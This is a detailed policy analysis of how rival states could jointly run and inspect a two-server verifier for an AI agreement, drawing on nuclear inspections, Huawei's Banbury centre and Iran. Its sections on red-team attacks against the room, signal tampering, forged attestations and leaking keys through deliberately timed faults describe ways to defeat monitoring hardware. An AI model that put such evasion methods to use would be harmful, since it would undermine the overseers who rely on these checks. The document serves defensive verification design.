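The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, have long inspected the same European plants, partly through what IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union* calls joint teams. ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) notes a difference in their powers: the European Commission can deal directly with a plant's operator, but the IAEA has to go through the government. To avoid buying two sets of expensive instruments for the same measurement, the inspectorates share some and at times use the operator's own.

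The written arrangement for sharing equipment matters more than who owns it. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) lists the parties that have to join the arrangement: the IAEA, any regional inspectorate such as Euratom, the state regulator and the plant operator. An independent team looks for weaknesses, and a deputy director general of the IAEA has to approve the result.

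*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes what the IAEA's partners give up when they share equipment with it. The equipment stays under IAEA or common seals, so partners can't touch it unless the IAEA is present. The IAEA has to approve and install every software patch. It may also withhold some data permanently, and it shouldn't share measurements until the operator has declared how much material it has. An operator that saw the measurements first could adjust its declaration to exploit their margin of error.

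Each inspectorate also needs to know that its data is genuine. Usually, the instrument signs each reading before the data leaves a sealed enclosure. Finch and colleagues describe an add-on for operator-owned instruments. It splits the signal close to the sensor and sends the inspectorate an authenticated, byte-for-byte copy without disturbing the operator's own feed. It was field-tested at Springfields, a British nuclear site, with a link to Euratom's data system. The optical splitters in the metal room do a similar job. In both cases, anyone who alters the signal before the split also alters the copy, so somebody still has to protect the sensor.

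Partners often resent these limits and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust partners want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. The IAEA assumes that its opponent has a state's resources, owns a copy of the equipment and knows everything about it except the passwords and secret keys.

They also warn that a partner can see from shared data when equipment has failed, which is a good time to cheat. The developer will know as soon as the rival's instructor stops transmitting, because it can see all the traffic. The rival should therefore treat the hours between a failure and the repair visit as the riskiest, and its people should check the seals first when they arrive.

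### Hiding secrets without hiding a violation

A host has honest reasons to keep inspectors away from some things, but a cheating host will give the same reasons. The usual compromise is *managed access*, in which the host may limit what inspectors see but must help them answer their question in another way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a surprise inspection may remove sensitive papers, log off computers, cover equipment (*shrouding*) and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings to inspect. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it kept from them is unrelated to the suspected violation.

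The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty let the host cover warheads to protect sensitive information, as long as inspectors could still see how many there were. If the host said a covered object wasn't a warhead, inspectors could test it with the neutron detectors described earlier.

A good cover therefore depends on a narrow question. For the metal room, the question is whether anyone has altered the servers or connected anything to them. The parties could divide things up like this:

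| What the developer may hide | What inspectors still need to know | How they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment along the corridor | No hidden cable runs from it to the room | They walk round the free-standing room and look above and below it |
| The contents of records | The server's memory is empty before it opens | Both parties watch the wipe and cut the power |
| Network plans for the main data centre | The room has only its two agreed fibres | They trace both fibres to the first splitter outside the room |

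The developer may not cover the cabinet's joints, the back of the server or the inside of a cable duct, because an alteration could be hidden there. If the developer insists on covering them, the rival should reject the visit and stop accepting answers. Baker found that states had agreed to let inspectors and their equipment get physically close to nuclear secrets despite the risk, so this much access has a precedent.

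### Huawei's evaluation centre

Britain tried supervised access to a company's secrets from 2010, when Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury. British operators wanted to use Huawei's equipment, but the government feared it might give China hidden access. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the analysts there held high-level British security clearances and could study the company's source code. From 2014, an oversight board led by British security officials reported on the centre's work each year.

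The centre showed that a company will open valuable code to a foreign government's cleared experts if it wants the business enough. In 2019, the board reported that the experts had found serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, and it could offer only limited assurance about the risk to British networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not attribute the defects to Chinese state interference.

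One reason was that analysts struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in those networks. Huawei built its software too inconsistently for them to reproduce it from the source code. The rival would face the same problem if the developer let it read the checking program but couldn't show that the servers ran it. The parties should build the program together from the published code, so they know which hash each server should report after a repair.

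The comparison with a treaty is imperfect. Huawei's secrets were on British soil, and Britain could buy from another supplier. In 2020 it ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks by the end of 2027. A rival state can't replace the developer with a more cooperative one.

### A visit to replace a GPU

Suppose a GPU fails in the rival's server on a Monday morning. A visit could go like this:

1. *Request.* The rival files a numbered request that names the fault, the cabinet, the people and the parts. Both instructors stop issuing answers, and the log records the time.
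2. *Notice.* The developer has 48 hours to prepare the route and put up covers. It may ask for one postponement of a day. After that, a refusal counts as a blocked inspection.
3. *Choosing the part.* A joint coin flip picks one of the spare servers in the jointly sealed store. Both parties check its seals, remove a GPU and carry it to the room together.
4. *Identity and tool checks.* Two people from each party meet at the outer door, and each side compares the other's faces and passports with a list agreed in advance. Phones, watches and bags stay outside. Nobody brings tools, because a complete set stays in a sealed box in the room.
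5. *Entry.* The developer's escorts lead the way along a fixed route. Each party removes its own padlock. One person reads the agreed script aloud, and another writes down the time of each step and any departure from it.
6. *Inspection before opening.* The rival's people photograph and check every seal before they break any. If one looks wrong, the repair stops and the alarm procedure begins.
7. *Opening.* The parties wipe the server's memory, cut the power and wait ten minutes. The rival's technician opens the cabinet and the server while the developer's two escorts watch the technician's hands. The instructor's enclosure stays closed.
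8. *Replacement.* The technician swaps the GPU. Both parties photograph the board and compare it with the pictures from the joint inspection site. Any unexplained difference, even a new screw, goes into the log.
9. *Disposal.* The parties examine the old GPU together in the room, since damage to it might be evidence of tampering. They then grind up its memory and any other chip that can store data.
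10. *Resealing.* Each party closes the cabinet with new seals, following the procedure described earlier.
11. *Restart.* Two card holders from each party approve the start. The servers report their software hashes, then check several test records with known answers, including some that break the rules.
12. *Signed record.* All four people sign two originals of the report, one for each party. Anyone who disagrees with a statement writes an objection beside it.

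The two-originals rule comes from the INF inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Disposal follows the practice of IANA, which destroyed two old cryptographic modules at its August 2026 ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate of the destruction.

Step 9 may void the GPU's warranty, because the maker may want a failed part back before honouring it. The parties should give up the warranty, since the price of a GPU matters far less than the risk of sending one away with secrets in it. Step 9 also means the rival cannot study the old part in its own laboratory. If the rival suspects tampering, it can ask to keep the part in the room under both parties' seals during the dispute.

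The developer might also cause faults on purpose, for example with surges on the power line, to make the rival open its cabinet more often. Records of the supply voltage, which both parties can read, would help expose this.

### From two servers to 12,500

If 5 per cent of servers need opening each month, two servers need little more than one escorted visit a year. At the same rate, a commercial cluster with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 eight-GPU servers needs 625 visits a month, or about 21 a day.

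The 5 per cent is an assumption, but Meta's experience suggests it is about right. Meta reported in 2024 that 148 faulty GPUs and 72 failures of GPU memory interrupted a 54-day stretch of training on 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 750 such faults a month. If each fault needed its own visit, technicians would open 6 per cent of the servers each month. Some faults need only a restart, but fans, cables and power supplies also fail.

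If each visit takes four hours and two inspectors, 625 visits a month take 5,000 inspector-hours. At 150 hours a month each, that requires about 33 inspectors, slightly more than the INF Treaty allowed at Votkinsk. The developer would need as many escorts. On average, more than three visits would be under way at any time, day and night.

The parties can reduce this burden in several ways:

- *Repair in rounds.* Leaving failed servers switched off and repairing them twice a week means eight or nine long visits a month, with about 70 servers opened on each. If a server waits three days on average, the cluster loses only about 0.5 per cent of its capacity.
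- *Attend a random sample.* Inspectors could turn up, unannounced, to one repair in ten. A developer that tampered during 20 repairs would have an 88 per cent chance of meeting an inspector at least once. It could still abandon the attempt when one arrived, so the inspectors should also examine some servers after their repair.
- *Watch the gate.* As at Votkinsk, inspectors could stay outside and check what enters and leaves. For 750 faulty GPUs a month, that means about 25 going in and 25 coming out each day.

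Gate monitoring suits an agreement that limits how many chips a site has. It can't show whether somebody inside has rewired a server, so it wouldn't protect a shared verifier. Random attendance doesn't suit the verifier either, because tampering with one or two machines could be enough to compromise it. The verifier gets so few visits a year that the rival can attend them all.

This is a strong argument for starting with the small room. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Inspectors and escorts who had managed a few repairs to two servers would be better prepared to plan for 12,500.

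### When the escort is the weak point

Each visit depends on people who could be bribed, bored or working as spies. The easiest way to reduce the risk of bribery is to add people, if the parties choose them at random. Suppose 5 per cent of the rival's inspectors would take the developer's money. With 625 visits a month, a lone inspector would be corrupt on about 31 of them. With two inspectors, both would be corrupt on fewer than two visits a month, and with three, all would be corrupt on about one visit a year. These figures assume that headquarters picks the team at random shortly before each visit, since corrupt colleagues would otherwise arrange to share a shift.

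IANA checks the backgrounds of its trusted people, including their financial records where the law allows, and repeats the checks at least every five years. Its auditors can't hold any of the keys. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for AI agreements too. For example, an escort who has seen a colleague accept a gift needs someone outside the local chain of command to report it to.

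Fatigue is harder to screen for. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse at Votkinsk, described sitting through 12-hour shifts in a small metal building. The 30 inspectors lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a full day ahead to go out, often without success. Another inspector told a reporter that the work was "very monotonous" and months could pass without a missile to inspect. IANA notes in its slides on the jammed safe that people in a windowless room "may lose their collegiality".

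Frequent rotation helps. For 16 months, the two senior American officers at Votkinsk took turns in charge every three or four weeks. On a repair visit, the parties can set a limit of four hours, keep the next day free in case the work overruns, and require whoever reads the script to wait for a spoken answer at every step. The rival's headquarters could also occasionally plant a harmless error, such as a wrong serial number on its own paperwork, to see whether its inspectors notice. It should put a sealed note of each test in the log beforehand, so that the developer can't mistake the test for an attempt to cheat.

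The developer's greatest worry is an inspector who is also a spy. At Votkinsk, the Americans had to list every item they brought, and officials in Moscow checked the items before they went on to the plant. Under New START, each side sent the names of its inspectors ahead for the other to accept. The treaty's inspection annex, published by the US nonprofit NTI, also covers accepted inspectors who turn out to be facing criminal charges in the host country. The developer should have similar rights, with a limit on rejections so that it can't exclude every inspector who understands GPUs.

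Searches won't stop inspectors from listening or making friends. Sanders recalled dinners with Soviet officials at a country house in the forest, and in the first year regular meetings between the two sides' commanders helped to settle practical problems. The same contact gives each side a chance to recruit the other's staff. Banning conversation would slow the visits and make disputes more likely. It would be better to require both teams to report private contacts, and to rotate staff before they have worked together for years.

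## Testing the arrangement and handling alarms

Before the two servers check any real records, the parties need to know how often somebody could get past the locks, seals, enclosures and escorts. To find out, they should have outsiders attack the finished room, because the engineers who built these protections tend to test for the attacks they had in mind while designing them.

### Separating builders from attackers

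Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project organised on this principle. Lucid, a startup, is fitting verification equipment to two servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, the same size as the shared verifier in the running example. The servers do live work inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid builds the equipment and repairs its weaknesses. The institute directs the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. They agree on the rules for publishing results, including failures, before testing starts.

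The equipment supports claims about where the servers are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. A management card starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs power readings. A programmable network card limits and records traffic, and a separate computer compares all the readings with a signed list of declared jobs. The attackers' goals include swapping the chip that stores the firmware, forging attestations, falsifying power readings, hiding network traffic and physically tampering with the hardware.

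To pass, the system must estimate computation from power readings to within 10 per cent. It must also detect an unauthorised move of the GPUs and any network traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid must fix every flaw rated high or critical. The targets do not include a detection rate for physical tampering, which is the most important figure for a shared verifier.

Lucid's account describes the plan but gives no results. Amodo, which is building its own pilot for rerunning computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s, described Lucid's testbed as already operating in the second half of 2026.

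Lucid acknowledges that scaling from two servers to 100,000 GPUs is an unsolved problem. The system can't reveal undeclared computers, and it limits and measures side-channel leaks without eliminating them. Lucid says this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The scaling problem matters little for a verifier that will only ever have two servers. A more serious limit is that a state's intelligence service could probably mount stronger attacks than the institute's team, so surviving the team's test would be only modest evidence of safety against a state.

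Few projects have got this far. Amodo's progress report on the field, the Verification SitRep, grades physical security and audits as not on track, according to Lucid. The same grade goes to the security of the servers that rerun computations, the installation of network taps and the reporting of results. Attack tests on recomputation have not started, though the underlying algorithms are much further along. Lucid quotes these grades to justify its own project, but other researchers give a similar picture. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says many of the approaches discussed are not ready for use at scale. It adds that tamper detection and layered defences could make covert attacks harder, although preventing physical tampering remains difficult.

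### Attacking a copy of the room

Unlike Lucid and its host, rivals have a reason to hide the weaknesses they find. If the developer's government finds a perfect way to attack the rival's cabinet, it gains by keeping it secret for later use. The rival has the same reason to hide a way of smuggling out records. Each party should still be free to attack the other's equipment, since any weakness it admits to finding is useful, but its silence doesn't show that the equipment is secure. Each party also has a strong interest in attacking its own equipment, and an outside team could earn a fee for every attack it demonstrates.

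A test might go like this:

1. The parties build a second room with equipment from the same batches as the first, and give the attackers full drawings.
2. The attackers write their plan without showing it to the builders. They deposit a hash of it, so they can't change it afterwards.
3. Before each practice inspection, a random draw decides whether the attackers tamper with the room or leave it alone.
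4. Ordinary inspectors examine the room in the time a real visit would allow. They know that some rooms are untouched, but not which.
5. The attackers reveal what they did, and both parties count the catches, misses and false accusations.
6. The parties publish the counts at once. They keep the details of a successful attack to themselves until they have fixed the weakness or an agreed deadline has passed.

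Organisations rarely wanted to fund this kind of blind test when researchers studied seals. Such a test takes a fair number of trials. If the inspectors catch ten attacks out of ten, the parties can be 95 per cent confident only that the true detection rate is above 74 per cent. To show that it is above 90 per cent, the inspectors must catch 29 out of 29. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attack that the team tried.

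### Why almost every alarm will be false

The same trial should measure false alarms, because even good sensors produce a lot of them. Suppose the room has 40 seals and sensors, and each gives one false alarm every two years. Together they give 20 a year. Suppose also that the chance of real tampering in any year is 5 per cent, and that the devices detect it 90 per cent of the time. Real alarms then average 0.045 a year, and the share of alarms that are real is

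0.045 / (20 + 0.045) ≈ 1/445.

A rival that accused the developer after every alarm would almost always be wrong. The 5 per cent annual chance of tampering is a guess, but even if it were 50 per cent, only about one alarm in 45 would be real.

One remedy is to act only when two independent devices both raise an alarm. Suppose the parties arrange the 40 devices in 20 pairs, so that an intruder has to get past both devices in a pair, and each device has an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting the intruder.

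| What counts as an alarm | False alarms | Tampering detected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either device | 20 a year | 99% | 1 in 405 |
| Both, at the same monthly visit | One every 2.4 years | 81% | 1 in 11 |
| Both, within 24 hours | One every 36 years | 81% | 3 in 5 |

Requiring both devices to agree makes an alarm far more believable, but the share of tampering that goes unnoticed rises from 1 to 19 per cent. The loss is much worse with weak devices. If each has only a 30 per cent chance of noticing, as in the earlier example of the seals, the chance of detection falls from 51 to 9 per cent. To deter cheating, the penalty for being caught would then have to be more than 11 times the gain, instead of about twice.

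The last row of the table also depends on both devices recording the time, which a passive seal can't do, and on their false alarms being unrelated. A power cut or a heavy lorry could set off two electronic sensors at the same time. If that happened to one pair each year, only about one double alarm in 26 would be real. The paired devices should therefore fail for different reasons.

The parties can avoid most missed cases by running a cheap check after any single alarm and taking the expensive steps only when a second signal supports it. Suppose the first check finds something wrong in 90 per cent of tampering cases and 2 per cent of false alarms. A bad result then raises the chance of tampering from one in 445 to about one in 11, and a bad result from a second, independent and equally accurate check raises it to about 82 per cent. If the first check finds nothing, the chance drops to about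 one in 4,400, and the parties can reasonably carry on.

An intruder might cause false alarms by shaking the room every week until everyone stopped paying attention. Every alarm should therefore get the same initial check, however many came before it, and a sudden rise in false alarms should prompt a visit.

### A graded response

The agreement should fix the order of the steps, and a deadline for each, before the first alarm. For the two servers, the steps could be:

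1. *Preserve the scene, within minutes.* Both instructors stop issuing answers, and nobody enters the room except in an emergency such as a fire. Each party saves its copy of the logs. The developer keeps sending hashes of its new records to the rival.
2. *Compare both parties' records, within a day.* The parties compare the sensor readings, the door log, the supply voltage and the signals copied by the optical splitters. If every log shows the same dip in voltage just before the alarm, they can close the case. If two copies of one log differ, somebody has altered a copy or a device has failed, and the response moves to the next step.
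3. *Exchange the unit, within three days.* The parties draw a replacement from the jointly sealed store and put the suspect unit under both parties' seals. The checks resume, so neither side gains by dragging out the argument. As with any replacement, they first dismantle another randomly chosen spare, since a cheat might have set off the alarm to bring a rigged one into use.
4. *Inspect jointly, within 30 days.* Engineers from both sides compare the suspect unit with its original photographs, and only then take it apart. A server can travel to the joint inspection site once the parties have confirmed that its memory is empty, but an instructor stays in the metal room.
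5. *Restart from a fresh baseline.* The parties take new photographs, fit new seals and load new keys. They then recheck a random sample of 300 records from the doubtful period.

The last step is possible because the rival can use its hashes to challenge old records long after the event, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes.

Stopping early saves a lot of time. If 18 of the 20 yearly alarms end after half a day and the other two take three days each, the servers are idle for 15 days, or 4 per cent of the year. If every alarm went as far as an exchange, they would be idle for up to 60 days.

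Some inspections will find neither a fault nor tampering. The parties shouldn't treat an unexplained alarm as proof of guilt, but several such alarms in a year could entitle the rival to more frequent visits. If an inspection finds tampering, the matter goes to the two governments, and every "compliant" answer since the last good baseline is suspended until the servers recheck the records.

### What inspectors could reconstruct in Iran

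The IAEA's experience in Iran shows what happens when a fresh baseline comes too late. Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran allowed the agency to monitor more than its ordinary inspections covered, including the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying it altogether in February 2021. Iran and the agency then agreed that the agency's equipment would keep recording and the data would stay in Iran under seal, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could use the data to fill the gap in its monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* quotes the agency's limit of three months between services of the equipment.

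The stopgap soon produced an ambiguous alarm. In June 2021, apparent sabotage at a workshop in Karaj destroyed one of four IAEA cameras. Euronews (2021) reported that Iran removed all four and that the footage from the destroyed camera was missing. The agency installed new cameras in December but couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. It concluded that it could no longer recover a full production record for two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows. It could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with its other information.

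A year later, Iran told the agency that it would remove the extra equipment, including 27 cameras. The IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the stored data if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. The cameras were not back in place in time. According to The Jewish Press (2022), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2022 that inspectors would also have to determine how complete and accurate the stored recordings were, and that "considerable challenges" would remain even then. Crisis Group also quotes his warning that a new baseline would take considerable time and would be more uncertain the longer the gap lasted.

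The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025) states that the agency will not be able to restore its knowledge of the production and current stock of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

Ordinary inspections of enriched uranium had continued, and inspectors last visited the three working enrichment plants between 27 May and 11 June 2025. Israeli strikes began on 13 June, the United States joined in, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Iran then suspended cooperation. The agency lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium too. In its report, it called for urgent action on this loss but did not describe it as permanent, probably because inspectors have a recent figure to start from. They estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, and they had verified 432.9 kg of it.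 If they return, they can weigh what is there and compare it with these figures. They have no equally recent count of centrifuges.

The inspectors have not regained access. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement terminated ten weeks later. In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) said that the agency could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored some of it, but satellites can't measure what is inside.

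The position was much the same in November 2026. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors, who should normally verify such material every month, had not done so for 17 months. Iran said talks on monitoring couldn't go ahead under the threat of American attack, while the agency suggested "technical and gradual measures". According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the strikes. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

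Unlike with the cameras, the rival can still check a period when the two servers were out of action, even one of six months, provided that the developer's hashes kept arriving. But if the hashes stop for a week, the developer can write that week's records afterwards, and no later check would show it. The rival should therefore treat an hour without hashes as more serious than a month without servers. It should also store the hashes and a copy of the sensor logs in its own capital, so that they are not held only on the host's territory, as the recordings were under Iran's arrangement.

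Some information lost during a gap in monitoring can't be recovered. The IAEA can't recover its missing centrifuge counts, and a fresh baseline of the verifier can't show whether somebody copied the developer's secrets during the gap. The deadlines should also run from the start of an interruption, whoever caused it. Saboteurs, foreign air strikes and the host's own decisions all interrupted monitoring in Iran, and the agency lost information each time.

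### A budget for faults

Most faults will be ordinary breakdowns, but a compromised machine can send a message by failing on purpose. The developer's instructor blocks wrong answers from the rival's side, but it can't distinguish an accidental breakdown from a deliberate one. Suppose the rival's equipment contains hidden code that has read the developer's encryption key. The code could work normally to send a 0 and fail to send a 1. Over 1,000 checks, it could send 1,000 bits, which is more than enough to leak the whole key, since the key may be only 256 bits long.

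A limit on faults shrinks this channel. If the checks stop at the *k*th fault, the number of possible patterns in *n* checks is at most

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*),

and the message can carry no more bits than the base-2 logarithm of that sum. The limit must still leave room for honest faults. The table assumes 1,000 checks a year and an average of two honest faults.

| Checks stop at | Most the faults can reveal | Chance that honest faults stop the checks |
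|---|---|---|
| 2nd fault | 19 bits | 59% |
| 5th fault | 43 bits | 5% |
| 10th fault | 78 bits | 0.005% |

Five alarms a year looks like a sensible limit. At that rate, a dishonest machine would need about six years to leak a 256-bit key through its alarms, and the developer can change its keys every year. Giving one combined answer for each batch of 100 records would cut the leak to about 9 bits a year, but a single fault would then delay the whole batch.

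When the faults use up the budget, the parties should replace the instructor and inspect the old one, without assuming that anyone has cheated. Any record that ends in a fault should go back in the queue until the servers give a proper answer. The developer can then use a fault to delay a bad result, but never to remove it.

Alarms can carry messages in the same way. Twenty alarms a year, each timed to the minute, could reveal up to about 319 bits, enough for the whole key. The door sensors should therefore be unable to receive data from the equipment that reads the records. Their only link to it should be a one-way wire that signals the server to clear its memory. The mesh around the instructor can't be separated in this way, but it can go off only once before the parties replace it, and the timing of one alarm in a year reveals at most about 19 bits.

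## Cost and intrusiveness compared with remote attestation

Spare servers, sealed cabinets and escorted repairs cost money, and they bring the rival's people into the developer's building. Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, needs only a network connection. A developer will ask why attestation isn't enough, and whoever pays for the metal room will ask how much the extra assurance costs.

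### What attestation costs

Attestation normally comes with confidential computing, which slows the server down by encrypting data as it moves between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured this slowdown on a server with eight Nvidia B200s by running each job with the protection on and then off.

One source of delay was the encrypted channel that carries commands to a GPU, which raised the time to send a command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test that imitated a language model writing text, each step needed about 181 commands, and sending them separately made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single command, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent.

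The other cause was encrypted traffic between GPUs, which increases when more GPUs share a model. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and 3 per cent slower on eight.

Servers running trained models lost 1 to 3 per cent of their speed when well configured, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent. The tests didn't measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine takes. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if the overhead looks small.

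Older hardware did worse in another test. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on one H100 in Google's cloud. Output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second for the smaller model and from 994 to 820 for the larger, losses of 15 and 17.5 per cent. The paper gives 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides the loss by the lower figure. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word. The two papers used different software as well as different GPUs, so the newer chip may not account for all of the improvement.

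A shared verifier can tolerate any of these losses because nobody is waiting for its answers. Reproducing results exactly is a bigger concern. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* notes that confidential computing blocks one fast method of sending data to several GPUs at once, so some operations have to run differently. This could change the rounding, so an honest record made with confidential computing off might not match the result when the two servers rerun the computation with it on. The parties should test for this before they treat a mismatch as suspicious.

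Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. One attested unit could then cover the whole rack, but the article doesn't report any measured slowdown from the encryption. It also cites an industry survey in which 84 per cent of organisations reported difficulty validating attestations, so even a remote check needs skilled staff.

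Even a small loss of output is expensive across a large fleet. At $300,000 for an eight-GPU server, 100,000 GPUs cost $3.75 billion. Losing 3 per cent of their output is like leaving 3,000 GPUs idle, which cost about $112 million to buy. Applying attestation everywhere would impose this loss on any developer that has not already accepted it by using confidential computing to protect its customers.

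Attestation could also become expensive if a hardware flaw compromised it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at their 2023 price of $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The 16 GPUs in the shared verifier would cost about half a million dollars at that price.

### What inspectors have cost

The world's largest inspection system is fairly cheap per site. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites. In 2023, when the totals were similar, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at such sites, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 11 days per site. The agency's regular budget for verification is roughly €150 million a year, or about €115,000 per site and €11,000 per day in the field, including the laboratories, cameras and analysts that support the inspections.

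A permanent presence costs far more. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what the United States would spend on the two INF missile plants, Votkinsk and Magna:

| | To set up | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| American inspectors at Votkinsk | $45–50 million | $10–20 million |
| Hosting Soviet inspectors at Magna | $105–110 million | $20–30 million |

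These are 1990 dollars, and American consumer prices are now about two and a half times as high. The estimates for running costs proved too high. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, reports that Congress's auditors later put the cost of both plants at $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars, or about $33 million today. The auditors left out most military salaries and the FBI's work against Soviet spies, so the full cost was higher.

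Even so, monitoring the two plants cost about ten times as much as a full year's quota of short inspections, which averaged $60,000 each. Krass doubted that the benefits justified the extra cost, and later treaties made less use of permanent monitoring.

Hosting Soviet inspectors cost the United States more than sending its own. The Congressional Budget Office counted 50 to 60 Americans for each three-week shift to host inspectors at Magna, and 30 to inspect at Votkinsk. The United States also reportedly spent about $100 million on securing communications around Magna so that the Soviet inspectors couldn't listen in, which did nothing to help verify missiles. The developer can avoid a similar expense by building the metal room well away from anything else worth spying on.

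### A budget for the two servers

The parties could guard the room around the clock instead of relying on seals and visits. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time guard works about 1,800 of them, so each post needs about 4.9 people. Keeping two guards from each party on duty would mean four posts, or about 20 people. At $150,000 each, they would cost about $3 million a year.

The guards cost five times the price of the two servers every year, but it is fairer to compare their cost with the price of the fleet whose records the servers check. If the developer has 100,000 GPUs, the guards cost less than 0.1 per cent of the fleet's price each year.

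The full budget might look like this. Apart from the servers and guards, the figures are rough allowances.

| Item | One-off | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 servers, including spares and those dismantled | $6 million | |
| Two metal rooms, one of them for attack tests | $3 million | |
| Engineering the instructors, relay and enclosures (40 engineer-years) | $10 million | |
| First attack test | $1 million | |
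| 20 guards | | $3 million |
| 12 inspection visits | | $0.6 million |
| Repairs, power and repeat tests | | $0.4 million |
| *Total* | *$20 million* | *$4 million* |

The allowance of $50,000 a visit is based on the cost of an INF inspection. That was $60,000, or about $150,000 in today's money, but an INF inspection used a team of ten, and the metal room needs only two inspectors.

The shared verifier's total cost over five years is $40 million, or about 1.1 per cent of the fleet's price, excluding the gateway that would capture the records. Cankaya wants any system added to existing AI hardware to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware's price, and ideally less than 1 per cent, because developers and governments might otherwise reject it. Without the gateway, the shared verifier roughly meets the stricter target.

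The guards could cost more than this. The Congressional Budget Office allowed $500 a day for a private contractor, including living costs and hardship pay, or about $1,250 today. At that rate the 20 guards would cost $5.6 million a year, and the five-year total would rise to about 1.4 per cent. New equipment also tends to cost more than its designers expect, but even if every one-off item cost five times as much, the total would be $120 million, or 3.2 per cent. A second verifier of the same design would cost less because it would need little new engineering.

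Guarding all 12,500 servers in the fleet this closely would be impractical. It would require 6,250 such rooms and about 125,000 people, and would cost nearly $19 billion a year, five times the price of the fleet.

A developer could instead set a budget and work out how many guard posts it would pay for. One per cent of the fleet's price, spread over five years, would pay for about ten posts, or one for every 1,200 servers, and ten per cent would pay for about 100, or one for every 120 servers. Guarding only the building's gates is affordable because the number of gates doesn't grow with the number of servers, but it leaves the servers inside unwatched.

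Random sampling makes the shared verifier cheap because the sample of 300 records worked out earlier is enough for a fleet of any size. The parties therefore need to guard only the two machines that do the checking.

### What each arrangement exposes

Money is a smaller obstacle than intrusiveness, meaning everything an arrangement exposes or restricts beyond the agreed answer. For the developer, it has five parts:

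- *Location.* A rival that knows where a data centre is can bomb it or spy on it.
- *Layout.* Corridors, cooling pipes and power lines reveal how much computing a site can do and where it is vulnerable.
- *Staff.* Visitors learn names, faces and habits, which help an intelligence service to recruit people.
- *Trade secrets.* These include model weights, customer data, and the way the developer connects and cools its chips.
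- *Operating freedom.* The developer may have to wait for permission to repair a machine, change its software or move it.

Attestation exposes little of the first three. Some proposals would have a chip prove where it is by answering signals from several known places. Scher and Thiergart note that this could reveal only its general location. But attestation normally reports a chip's firmware version, which could tell the rival which known flaws the developer hasn't fixed. It also limits operating freedom, because the developer can't update the attested software until both parties have approved the new hash.

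Physical visits expose all five to some degree, but the metal room limits the exposure because visitors see only one route, one room and a few escorts. They never enter the main computing halls.

Nobody has a good way to measure the harm from this exposure. According to Krass, Congress's technology advisers tried to weigh the secrets the United States gained from inspections against those it lost, but found it difficult to get any such assessment. Krass doubted that one existed, because the gains and losses can't be measured on the same scale. Negotiators can still check, for each of the five parts, whether an arrangement needs to expose it.

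### Five arrangements compared

The first table estimates what five arrangements would cost for the two servers. The second compares what they reveal and how they fail.

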